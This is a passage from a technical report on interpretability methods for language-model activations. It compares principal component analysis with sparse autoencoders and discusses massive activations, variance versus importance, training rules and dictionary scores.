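Even a complete account of the MLP neurons would not decompose the residual stream. The stream is a running sum of the original token vector and the outputs of the attention and MLP layers, and the neurons account only for the MLP outputs. The earlier MLP layers also have far more neurons in total than the stream has dimensions, so many different combinations of neuron activations could add up to the same vector. A researcher who has only that vector cannot tell which combination produced it.

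Some studies of "neurons" are about the stream. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, use "neurons" to mean what this report calls standard coordinates. In Gemma 2 2B, they found the 80 coordinates with the highest average activation for each of four parts of speech. These sets overlapped by about 38%, compared with 18% for the latents of an SAE with about 16,000 latents. This is evidence that the SAE separates the parts of speech better than the standard coordinates do, which is unsurprising if those coordinates are mostly arbitrary. It does not show that SAE latents separate them better than MLP neurons do.

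Superposition may therefore be a problem for the residual stream even if Goodfire is right about neurons. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues for superposition in the stream but not in the neurons. The stream needs compression much more, since it carries information for all the later layers in relatively few dimensions. If the MLP neurons used superposition as well, the interference would add too much noise. This is an argument about what an efficient network would do, and it needs testing in trained models. If it is right, we can infer little about which directions to use in the residual stream from evidence that MLP neurons have clear meanings.

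## Principal components and the difference between variance and importance

The axes of the residual stream are mostly arbitrary, so researchers who want to decompose it have to look for directions in the recorded activations. The oldest way to do this is principal component analysis (PCA), which goes back to Pearson in 1901 and Hotelling in 1933. PCA is fast and always gives the same answer on the same data. But it ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them, and a network may rely heavily on a direction along which its activations hardly vary.

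### The algorithm

PCA starts from the matrix of recorded activations and has four steps.

1. Centre the data: compute the average activation μ and subtract it from every row.
2. Form the covariance matrix C, which is the average of (x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ over all activations. It has *d* rows and *d* columns. The entry in row i and column j is positive if coordinates i and j tend to rise and fall together.
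3. Find the eigenvectors of C, which are the unit vectors v for which Cv = λv. Sort them by their eigenvalues λ, from largest to smallest. These are the principal components v₁, v₂, and so on.
4. Project each activation onto the components. The coefficient of component i is cᵢ = vᵢ · (x − μ).

The variance of the activations along a unit vector v is vᵀCv, which equals λ if v is an eigenvector of C with eigenvalue λ. A component's share of the total variance is therefore its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. The first component is the direction of greatest variance. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones (Dyer and Kording, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, 2023).

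The first *k* components also give the smallest squared reconstruction error possible with *k* directions. By Pythagoras' theorem, an activation's squared distance from the mean equals the squared length of its projection plus the squared error. That distance doesn't depend on which directions are chosen, so the directions that keep the most variance also leave the least error.

PCA therefore solves a compression problem exactly. Treating the components as features requires assuming that the layer has at most *d* features, that their directions are orthogonal, and that the ones with the most variance matter most. Barez and colleagues object that features often correlate or partly overlap, and that much of what researchers want to know depends on context in ways variance alone can't capture.

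### What happens when features overlap

Suppose a layer with two dimensions stores two independent features, "in French" along (1, 0) and "about cooking" along (0.6, 0.8). These directions are 53 degrees apart. If the features have strengths a and b, each with a variance of 1, the activation is x = a(1, 0) + b(0.6, 0.8) and the covariance matrix is

C = [[1.36, 0.48], [0.48, 0.64]]

The covariance matrix has eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4, so the principal components account for 80% and 20% of the variance. The first component is (0.894, 0.447), which bisects the angle between the two features. The second is (0.447, −0.894), which points along their difference. Their coefficients are 0.894(a + b) and 0.447(a − b), apart from a constant, so neither measures a single feature. Someone who read the passages with the highest coefficients on the first component would find French novels, English recipes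 and French recipes, and might conclude that the network mixes the two subjects.

PCA does better on the stronger feature if the variances differ. If "in French" had nine times the variance of "about cooking", the first component would be 3 degrees away from the "in French" direction. But the second component must be at right angles to the first, so it would be 40 degrees away from the "about cooking" direction.

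Correlation causes the same problem even without overlap. If two features are at right angles, with equal variance and a correlation of 0.6, PCA again returns their sum, with 80% of the variance, and their difference, with 20%. We can't tell from the PCA output alone whether overlap or correlation is the cause. Dyer and Kording illustrate this with three datasets that have the same principal components: a single cloud of points, a mixture of several clouds, and a line drawing of a dinosaur.

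If three independent features have equal variance and lie at 120 degrees to one another, the variance is the same in every direction, so PCA cannot single out any direction. PCA recovers features exactly when they are orthogonal and uncorrelated and have different variances. Superposition, if it occurs, breaks the orthogonality condition.

### Massive activations

In many language models, a few extremely large vector entries determine the first principal component. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as a single entry of a residual-stream vector whose magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, the largest entry was about 2,600 and the median 0.2. A short text produced at most four such entries out of about 40,000. They always appeared in the same two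 standard coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

These entries hardly change from one text to another, but they dominate the variance because PCA measures variance across token positions, and the entries are huge at a few positions and ordinary at all the others. For example, suppose that in every sequence of 128 tokens, one coordinate is 2,000 at the first token and about zero elsewhere. Its variance is 2,000² × (1/128) × (127/128), or about 31,000. If the layer has about 4,100 other coordinates with a standard deviation of 0.5 each, their variances add up to about 1,000. The first component then has 97% of the variance, but it only distinguishes the first token from the rest.

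In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this. If M is the squared length of the first token's activation and R is the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, then a single direction accounts for at least M/(M + R) of the total squared length. When M is nine times R, that is at least 90%. The theorem applies to activations before centring, but centring changes little when one token in a long sequence is the outlier. They also tested the cause in Llama 3 8B by removing the first MLP layer's contribution to the first token. An entropy measure of how evenly the activations spread over different directions then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5, instead of falling to 0.02.

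The effect is large in real models. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ran PCA on the middle layers of ten language models and found that the first component accounted for 70% (Gemma 2 9B) to 99.9% (Qwen 2.5 7B) of the variance, with 97% in GPT-2. The share also depends on the layer. In Pythia-1.4B it was 93 to 94% at layers 3 and 12 but 11% at the last layer.

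The first component's share of the variance can also depend on which tokens the researcher includes. When Delisle and Tan left out the first position, that share fell from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen 2.5 7B it stayed at 99.7%, so the outliers there must also occur at later positions. The choice of tokens may explain an apparent conflict with *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), which found no very large entries in Llama 3 8B and needed hundreds of components to reach 50 to 90% of the variance. Both results could be right if that study's data contained few first tokens.

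The model's accuracy depends on these outliers. Setting four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B reduced its average accuracy on a set of benchmarks from 69% to 37%, but fixing them at their usual values left its accuracy unchanged. Sun and colleagues concluded that massive activations work as constants, which the model uses to direct attention to a few tokens with little meaning. When they built such constants into the attention layers before training, the model no longer developed massive activations. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) instead added a separate, protected channel for the model's answer, and the outliers reappeared inside that channel.

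A first component of this kind is essential to the model but contains almost no information about the text. It is therefore worth checking which tokens have the largest coefficients, and repeating the analysis without them, before interpreting a first component. Such a component also distorts the usual scores for sparse autoencoders.

### Variance and sensitivity

Variance can be misleading even without outliers, because the effect of a direction also depends on how strongly later layers respond to it. Suppose a later layer computes y = 0.01u + w, where u and w are independent coefficients along two directions, with variances of 100 and 1. PCA ranks the first direction highest because it has 99% of the variance in the activations. But that direction contributes only 0.01² × 100 = 0.01 to the variance of y, about 1% of the total, while the second contributes 1.

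Two networks can compute the same outputs but give the same feature different variances. If we multiply the stored strength of a feature by 10 and divide every weight that reads it by 10, the feature's variance grows 100-fold and the output stays the same. This ignores the rescaling that real transformers apply before each layer. Training may favour some scales over others, but a researcher who sees only the activations can't tell how large the reading weights are.

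Directions that carry information researchers care about can have very little variance. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained classifiers to separate true from false statements using a model's activations at layer 25. On three of nine tasks, the direction the classifier found accounted for only 0.5 to 1% of the variance, while the highest-variance direction at right angles to it accounted for 28 to 36%. On another task, the truth direction accounted for 29%. PCA could therefore easily miss the information, although a classifier alone can't show that the model uses it.

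In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) found that two of the 768 directions in GPT-2's residual stream after block 3 accounted for 90% of the variance. Salfati then intervened on the model by keeping only the highest-variance directions in blocks 3 to 8, and measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 47 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 47 equally likely tokens.

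| Directions kept | Share of variance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 768 (all) | 100% | 47 |

The top row is less surprising than it looks. GPT-2 has massive activations at the first token, and these probably account for most of the 90% of variance in the top two directions. Keeping 95% of the total variance therefore means losing about half of the variance outside those two directions. The result for 256 directions is better evidence, because they keep about 99% of the variance outside the top two and perplexity still triples.

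The experiment used one dataset, with 8,192 tokens to find the directions and 16 text samples to evaluate the model. The perplexities are therefore rough estimates, though a rise from 47 to 3,441 is far too large to be noise. More seriously, the experiment had no control that removed other directions. The results show that the low-variance directions matter together, but not that any one of them matters more than a high-variance direction.

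Salfati also compared two sets of 128 directions at block 15 of Mistral 7B, another open-weight model. One set contained the directions with the highest variance, and the other contained the directions that correlate most with directions in the final block's output, found by canonical correlation analysis (CCA). The two sets overlapped by 4%.

The 4% figure is weak evidence either way, and it is hard to interpret because Salfati does not define the overlap. On a common definition, two random sets of 128 directions in Mistral's 4,096 dimensions would overlap by 128/4,096, or about 3%. The high-variance directions would then be barely better than random ones at locating the predictive directions, which would support Salfati's claim. But the CCA fitted 4,096 dimensions on each side using only 8,192 tokens, so it can find near-perfect correlations by chance. Salfati used regularization, which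 reduces this problem but may not remove it. CCA also ignores scale, so a direction can count as highly predictive because it predicts a tiny fluctuation in the last block that has no effect on the output.

Salfati also defines importance as variance times sensitivity, reports that a little noise has about the same effect along all 768 directions of GPT-2, and concludes that importance is spread broadly. This does not follow, because if sensitivity is uniform, importance must be exactly as concentrated as variance. The perplexity results suggest that it isn't, perhaps because the effect of adding a little noise is a poor guide to the effect of removing a direction altogether.

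### Easy features take up more variance than hard ones

Controlled experiments give clearer evidence, because the experimenter knows which features the network has to compute. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small MLP to report two features of a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were on. The network learned to report both perfectly, even for inputs it had not seen in training.

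They then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature accounted for, by regressing the activations linearly on the feature's value. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues report in *Representation biases* (2025), a follow-up aimed at neuroscientists, that the easy feature accounted for over 50% and the hard one for about 5%. A plot of the first two principal components shows two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, but doesn't visibly show the hard feature. Someone who relied on this plot would wrongly conclude that the network computes only the easy feature.

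The hard feature accounted for only a small share of the variance, but the network still used it. Lampinen and colleagues took the average difference between activations with and without the hard feature and added it to the activations or subtracted it from them. This changed the network's answer about the hard feature but not its answer about the easy one. Changing the answer about the easy feature required a larger shift in the activations. When they kept only the top two principal components, the network still got the easy feature right every time, but its answers about the hard one were no better than guessing until they kept at least four. When they dropped the top components instead, the network's answers about the hard feature remained more accurate than those about the easy one.

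Lampinen and colleagues identify two main causes of the gap in variance between easy and hard features. First, networks learn easy features earlier, and features learned earlier end up with more variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Second, a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways, which produce different intermediate results. For example, it can compute "exactly one of X and Y" as "X or Y, but not both", or as "X without Y, or Y without X". The intermediate results account for variance that a regression on the final answer doesn't capture. When the researchers included the variance explained by every pattern of the four relevant inputs, the gap remained large for networks trained on both features at once. It disappeared only when they also trained on the hard feature first.

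Features present in 10% of the training examples also took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. This is partly because a feature that is either on or off has a variance proportional to p(1 − p), where p is how often it is on. For features of equal strength, this factor is 0.25 for one that is on half the time, 0.09 for one that is on 10% of the time, and about 0.0001 for one that is on for one token in 10,000. PCA is therefore especially likely to miss rare features, which are also the ones that the toy models of superposition stored along overlapping directions.

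The bias toward easy features is not universal. Lampinen and colleagues found similar patterns in transformers and some image networks, but in residual networks trained on pictures of single objects, shape accounted for more variance than colour, even though colour was easier to learn. Certain combinations of training settings also slightly reversed the bias in small MLPs. All these networks were small and trained on artificial tasks, so we shouldn't expect the 10-to-1 ratio in a language model. But the experiment shows that a network can use two features equally well when one has ten times the variance of the other.

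### Phantom oscillations

PCA can also produce misleading patterns. Shinn (2023) showed that data that change smoothly over time or space, or contain shifted copies of the same signal, yield wave-shaped principal components even if nothing in the data oscillates. Shinn called these phantom oscillations.

In a blog post, Konstantin (2012) generated one random pattern of 250 numbers, made 1,000 copies, and shifted each copy by a random amount, with numbers that fell off one end reappearing at the other. The original pattern is an irregular series of steps, but the main principal components of the shifted copies are sine and cosine waves.

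The explanation is that the similarity between two points in such data depends only on the distance between them. Suppose *n* points lie on a ring, and g(m) is the similarity of any two points that are m steps apart. The coordinates of the points along the principal components come from the eigenvectors of the table of all these similarities. If we multiply the table by a wave cos(kj) that fits the ring a whole number of times, the result at point i is

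Σₘ g(m) cos(k(i − m)) = cos(ki) × Σₘ g(m) cos(km)

The sine terms cancel because g(m) = g(−m). The result is the same wave multiplied by a constant, so the wave is an eigenvector. This derivation doesn't assume that anything oscillates. *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* (2026) notes that the same holds approximately for points along a line, except near its ends.

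Random walks have this problem too. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that for a long walk in many dimensions, most of the variance is in the first few components. Plotting any two components against each other gives a Lissajous curve, the path of a point whose two coordinates oscillate at different frequencies. The first component follows cos(πt) as t goes from 0 to 1, and the second follows cos(2πt), which equals 2cos²(πt) − 1. Plotting the second against the first therefore gives a parabola, which turns halfway through the walk even though the walk itself has no turning point there. The first component has about 61% of the variance, so a high share of the variance does not rule out this mistake.

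This matters for interpretability because researchers often plot how a network changes over training, or how an activation changes from layer to layer. The residual stream is a running sum, so it could resemble a random walk if successive layers added unrelated vectors. The LessWrong post *the purposeful drunkard* warns that PCA plots of such data can look structured even when the layers process it without any pattern. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) used PCA to follow transformers during training and found turning points in the plots. The paper treats these as meaningful only because the models' loss on unfamiliar data changed in a matching way.

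Waves in the components can still reflect real structure in the data. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) studied why language models place the months on a circle and historical years along a rippled curve. They found that how often two months occur together in text depends mainly on the interval between them. They derived the shapes mathematically from this property, and their predictions matched both simple word vectors and large language models. The circle persisted in word vectors even after they removed every sentence that mentioned two months, because the use of many other words also varies with the season.

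The circle for the months corresponds to a real cycle. For the years, the higher components rise and fall several times between the earliest year and the latest. Similar contexts for nearby years are enough to produce this pattern, so it doesn't mean that the model represents history as cyclical.

*From Neurons to Neutrons* (Kitouni, Nolte et al., 2024) suggests two ways to check whether components are meaningful, one of which is to look at their shapes. Phantom oscillations typically have a different frequency in each component, and slower waves have more variance. Kitouni and colleagues also found other patterns, such as a split between even and odd numbers of protons, in a network trained to predict properties of atomic nuclei.

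The other check is to keep only the top components and run the rest of the network. In the nuclear network, a small number of components recovered most of the accuracy, the opposite of what Salfati found in GPT-2. Kitouni and colleagues also cite work by Ashkboos and others that used PCA to shrink language models with little loss in performance. How well variance tracks importance therefore seems to depend on the network and on how much the researcher removes, so it is worth testing each time.

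### Where PCA remains useful

PCA performs poorly as a general way to find features. In benchmarks that Barez and colleagues review, it did worse than most other methods, including SAEs, at steering models and detecting concepts. It did better than SAEs in some tests of locating where a model stores a given variable, though simple methods trained on labelled examples generally did better still.

PCA works much better when researchers choose inputs that vary mainly in the property they care about. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used it this way in *The Assistant Axis* to study the characters that language models can play. They wrote 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, with five prompts for each, and had three open-weight models answer 240 questions in every role. For each role, they discarded out-of-character answers and averaged the activations over the rest. They then ran PCA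 on 377 to 463 of these role vectors, depending on the model.

The averaging removes much of the variation that would otherwise dominate, such as the topic of a question or the position of a token. Between 4 and 19 components accounted for 70% of the variance among roles. In all three models, the first component ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewer and consultant, and the roles' positions along it had correlations above 0.92 between models. The models' default assistant character was close to one end of this component and nearer the middle of the others. Later components were harder to interpret, and the third differed substantially between models.

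Lu and colleagues used evidence other than variance to show that the direction matters. They subtracted the average role vector from the default assistant's activation, which gave a direction similar to the first component (cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer). Steering the models away from the assistant end made them more willing to take on other identities, and steering toward it made them more resistant to prompts that use a persona to get harmful answers. The first component worked about as well in these tests as the direction found by subtraction.

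They nevertheless recommend the subtraction to anyone repeating the work, because the first component in another model may not be the assistant direction. The first component also depends on the list of roles, and a list made up mostly of professions could easily produce a different one. PCA helped them notice a contrast they had not specified in advance, which they could then measure directly.

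## How a sparse autoencoder builds its dictionary

PCA mixes features whose directions overlap, and it can't return more directions than the layer has dimensions. An SAE has neither limit, but it has to rebuild each activation from only a few of its directions. The principal components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, but no similar formula gives the best dictionary for an SAE. Researchers have to train the SAE, and the dictionary depends on how they train it.

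### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two parts. The encoder computes an activation value cᵢ for each latent, and the decoder uses these values to rebuild the activation:

cᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + sᵢ)

x̂ = b + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₘdₘ

Here eᵢ is the latent's encoder direction, sᵢ is a bias, dᵢ is its decoder direction, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training sets all of these, along with the offset b. In the original design, it does so by minimising this loss over many recorded activations:

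L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₘ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with the latents' activations, and the researcher chooses λ to set its weight. The decoder directions normally have a fixed length of 1. Otherwise, the SAE could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every cᵢ and doubling every dᵢ. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) prevented this by multiplying each cᵢ in the penalty by the length of dᵢ, instead of fixing the lengths.

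For example, suppose an SAE with two latents has learned the two features that PCA failed to separate, with decoder directions (1, 0) for "in French" and (0.6, 0.8) for "about cooking". Its encoder directions are (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), and b and the biases are zero. A French text that touches on cooking has the activation 2(1, 0) + 0.5(0.6, 0.8) = (2.3, 0.4). The encoder computes c₁ = 2.3 − 0.75 × 0.4 = 2 and c₂ = 1.25 × 0.4 = 0.5, which are the strengths of the two features. For an English recipe with the activation (0.6, 0.8), it computes c₁ = 0 and c₂ = 1.

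The French latent reads along (1, −0.75) but writes along (1, 0), because only (1, −0.75) is at right angles to the cooking direction. If it read along (1, 0), it would falsely read 0.6 on the English recipe. Garg and colleagues' theorem on superposition also distinguishes reading directions from storage directions. Some early SAEs used one direction for both. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues report in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) that sharing a direction did no harm in the residual stream but sometimes made results worse in MLP layers.

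### One training step

Now suppose training is still under way. The French latent is as before, but the second latent reads and writes along (0, 1), and λ is 0.2. On the English recipe, c₁ = 0 and c₂ = 0.8, so the reconstruction is (0, 0.8) and the error is (0.6, 0). The squared error is 0.36 and the penalty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the loss is 0.52.

Gradient descent moves each parameter in the direction that reduces the loss. The derivative of the loss with respect to d₂ is −2c₂(x − x̂) = (−0.96, 0). With a learning rate of 0.1, d₂ becomes (0.096, 1), which we then rescale to length 1. The derivative with respect to c₂ is −2d₂ · (x − x̂) + λ = 0.2, so e₂ changes to (−0.012, 0.984) and s₂ to −0.02, which makes the encoder slightly less sensitive. The loss on the same input is now 0.43. The decoder direction has turned from 90 degrees to 84.5, toward the cooking direction at 53 degrees.

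Real training averages the gradient over a large batch before each step. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a set of SAEs from Google, used batches of 4,096 activations.

The French latent didn't change in this step because its ReLU gave zero, so small changes to its parameters would not have affected the loss. A latent that is inactive on every input therefore stops learning, and researchers call it dead. About 65% of the latents in Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE were dead. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in an SAE with 16 million latents by starting each latent's encoder direction equal to its decoder direction and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones missed.

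### What sparsity adds and why the dictionary is wide

PCA uses only the covariance matrix, so if our two features are independent and have equal variance, it returns their sum and their difference, whether each is active on half of all inputs or on 1%. But when each is active on only 1%, almost every nonzero activation lies along one of the two feature directions, and the L1 penalty makes use of this.

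Both the feature directions and the principal components can reconstruct every activation in the plane exactly, so only the penalty distinguishes them. The table gives the sum of the coefficients' absolute values when each active feature has strength 1.

| Input | Feature directions | Principal components |
|---|---|---|
| French, not about cooking | 1 | 1.34 |
| About cooking, not French | 1 | 1.34 |
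| French and about cooking | 2 | 1.79 |

The principal components have a lower penalty than the feature directions only when both features are active. If each feature is independently active with probability p, the feature directions have the lower average penalty whenever p is below about 76%. For features that are active on a small share of inputs, the penalty therefore clearly favours the feature directions, which are the correct decomposition.

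A dictionary needs a direction for each feature, so if a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, as the superposition hypothesis claims, the dictionary needs more directions than dimensions. The encoder then has to work out more coefficients than it has input numbers. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) point out that this is possible only because most of the coefficients are zero, and that finding the exact solution is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in all cases.

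They tried several classic algorithms before choosing an SAE, which is a weaker method, because an SAE can handle billions of activations and a stronger algorithm might extract features that the network itself can't access. An SAE's encoder is a matrix multiplication followed by a ReLU, much like the first half of an MLP layer, so it should be about as capable as the network at separating overlapping features. This is a reasonable argument for a simple encoder, but it doesn't show that the encoder and the network separate the same features.

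### Ways to enforce sparsity

The L1 penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate how strongly features are active, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose one feature is active with true strength a, along a decoder direction of length 1. If the autoencoder gives it strength c, the loss is (a − c)² + λc, where λ is the weight of the penalty. The loss is smallest at c = a − λ/2, or at c = 0 if a is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a true strength of 3 becomes 2.8, 1 becomes 0.8, and 0.1 becomes 0.

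Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, found shrinkage in SAEs trained on Pythia-70m. In every layer but the last, the reconstructions were on average less than 90% as long as the original activations. They then rescaled the latents and retrained the decoder without the penalty. This reduced the squared error by 9% and reversed 24% of the damage to the model's perplexity, so shrinkage caused some of the error but not most of it. Weakly active latents needed proportionally more correction, as the formula predicts, but so did frequently active ones, which the formula doesn't explain.

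Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues responded in 2024 with the Gated SAE, which separately calculates whether each latent is active and how strongly. The L1 penalty applies only to the first calculation, so it no longer pulls down the estimated strength.

Gao and colleagues removed the penalty. Their TopK SAE keeps the k largest latent values for each activation and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses L0 (the average number of active latents) directly instead of tuning λ to reach it. To check for shrinkage, they kept the same latents active and searched for the values that best reconstructed each activation. These values were larger on average than the encoder's in ReLU SAEs, but not in TopK SAEs. Correcting the values closed only part of the accuracy gap between the two designs, which suggests that TopK also leads to a better choice of latents or directions.

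TopK uses the same number of latents for a comma as for a word that carries a lot of meaning. BatchTopK relaxes this by applying the limit to a whole batch. With k = 2 and three tokens, it keeps the six largest values overall, so one token might get four latents and the others one each. Because a token's result shouldn't depend on which other tokens are in the batch, researchers estimate a fixed threshold to use after training. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. They report that BatchTopK reconstructs activations better than TopK, but that comparisons with a third method, JumpReLU, gave mixed results.

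JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged, and values below it become zero. Suppose our French latent reads along (1, 0), so that it gets 1 from a French text and a false 0.6 from an English recipe. An ordinary ReLU with a bias of −0.6 removes the false reading but also reduces the true one to 0.4. JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.7 returns 0 for the recipe and 1 for the French text. Its penalty counts active latents instead of adding up their values, so it doesn't shrink those values. However, a tiny change in a threshold usually leaves the count the same, so the count's gradient is usually zero. Researchers therefore train the thresholds with an approximate gradient.

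Matryoshka training, named after the nested Russian dolls, is meant to keep general features from breaking up into narrower ones, as they tend to do in large dictionaries. A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct the activation several times, for example with its first 1,000 latents, then with its first 10,000, and then with all of them. The first group has to cover the activations by itself, which favours general features in that group. Researchers can combine this with any of the rules above. McDougall and colleagues used it with JumpReLU in Gemma Scope 2, but they list whether it solves the problem as an open question.

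No rule is best in every case, and the level of sparsity can matter as much as the rule. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a test on artificial data with 128 known features, in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them with k = 20 but only 23.4% with k = 50. With a language model, nobody knows the right value of k in advance.

### What an SAE assumes

An SAE's dictionary is a list of the network's features only if four separate assumptions hold.

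1. Features are directions. If the network represents something as a circle, as some models do with the days of the week, an SAE can only approximate it with several latents.
2. Few features are active at once. Bricken and colleagues based this on the small number of features that researchers already understood, most of which were rare. Some training methods enforce it strictly. McDougall and colleagues added a penalty that eliminated every latent active on more than 10% of tokens, so a feature that is active on half of all tokens can't have a latent of its own in those SAEs.
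3. Features have non-negative strengths. A principal component or a gated neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative, but a latent can't. If a network stores sentiment along one line, with praise at one end and complaint at the other, the SAE needs two latents for it.
4. The sparsest accurate code is the right one.

The fourth assumption doesn't follow from the other three. Suppose our example SAE had a third latent along (0.894, 0.447), halfway between the directions for French and cooking. It could then rebuild the activation of a French recipe, (1.6, 0.8), using only this latent with a coefficient of 1.79, instead of using the French and cooking latents with coefficients of 1 each. The new code would be sparser and equally accurate, but it would be a worse description of the network if the network handles language and subject separately.

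In an extreme case described by Gao and colleagues, an SAE with unlimited latents could give every possible activation its own latent and reconstruct each one perfectly with a single active latent. It would get the best possible scores for accuracy and sparsity but explain nothing. Researchers have documented milder versions of this problem in real dictionaries, including feature splitting and what Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call feature absorption. The next section covers both.

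### Labelling the latents

Training gives each latent a number but no meaning, so researchers have to label the latents afterwards, in much the same way as neurons.

Cunningham and colleagues adapted a procedure OpenAI had developed for neurons. They recorded each latent's activation on 50,000 text fragments of 64 tokens and rescaled the values to whole numbers from 0 to 10. They then gave GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments with the highest activations, and GPT-4 wrote a description of the latent. GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the latent's activation at each token of ten other fragments, five highly activating and five random. The latent's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

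The scores of the first five latents in one of their dictionaries varied widely. The description "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, while "legal terms and court case references" scored only 0.19. "Actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, so that description was useless for predicting the activations.

This kind of test can give high scores to descriptions that are too broad. Gao and colleagues give an example from OpenAI's earlier work on labelling neurons, where one unit was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" got a high score, although it also covers every other use of the word. The problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific, because a broad description then covers more text on which the latent is inactive. Random passages mostly don't reveal the mistake, but adding passages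 that nearly fit the description and don't activate the latent would.

A label based on the input can also be tested against the output. Bricken and colleagues gave a language model a latent's label and asked which tokens the latent makes more likely. The model was right 74% of the time for latents, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing.

### Scoring a dictionary

Researchers usually report three numbers for a whole dictionary. The first is L0, the average number of latents active for each activation. Fewer active latents make each activation easier to read but harder to reconstruct, so the other two numbers are only comparable between SAEs with a similar L0. When Cunningham and colleagues varied λ, reconstruction accuracy and sparsity traded off smoothly, with no bend in the curve to suggest a natural number of active latents. They took this as some evidence that there is no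 single correct way to divide activations into sparse parts.

The second number is the variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − μ‖²)

where μ is the average activation. An SAE that always returned μ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Massive activations can inflate this score. If the first token's outliers account for 97% of the variance, an SAE that reproduces them exactly but captures only half of everything else scores 98.5%. McDougall and colleagues therefore left out special tokens, such as the one that marks the start of a text, when they computed their averages. Gao and colleagues rescaled every activation to length 1, which stops a few huge vectors from dominating the average.

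Like PCA, this score treats all variance as equally important. The third number, the splice loss, measures how much the errors affect the model's predictions. Researchers replace the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions, run the rest of the network, and record how much the loss rises. In Gemma Scope 2, SAEs for the residual stream and for MLP outputs left similar shares of the variance unexplained, but splicing in the residual-stream SAEs raised the loss more. This is probably because the residual stream carries everything the later layers receive, while an MLP output is only one contribution to it.

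Many papers convert the splice loss into a percentage of loss recovered, where 100% means the model's loss doesn't rise and 0% means the reconstruction is no better than setting the activations to zero. This can make a poor reconstruction look excellent, because a model with its residual stream set to zero is useless. If the normal loss is 2.0 and zeroing the stream raises it to 10.0, an SAE that raises the loss to 2.16 recovers 98%, even though a rise of 0.16 is a serious loss of ability for a language model.

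Gao and colleagues' SAE for GPT-4 scored 98.2% on this measure. They preferred to estimate how much computing power it would take to train a model from scratch to the same loss. With their SAE inserted, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4. This comparison gives a much better idea of how much was missing than the 98.2% score does.

None of these scores measures whether the latents are the network's own features. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to guide their training and found none satisfactory. They tried the total information needed to describe the activations with the SAE, but it generally didn't track how interpretable the latents were. As of late 2025, McDougall and colleagues still saw no consensus on a reliable measure.

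### The unexplained remainder

The part of an activation that the SAE does not reproduce, x − x̂, is often substantial. Templeton and colleagues' SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in the second layer of Pythia-70m with an SAE's reconstructions, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40.

SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly for several reasons. In SAEs with an L1 penalty, the penalty shrinks the coefficients. The encoder also introduces error because it has to compute every coefficient in a single step. When Gao and colleagues searched for better values for the active latents, reconstruction improved even in TopK SAEs, which have no shrinkage. Dictionaries also miss some features altogether, since wider SAEs contain latents for things that narrower ones leave out.

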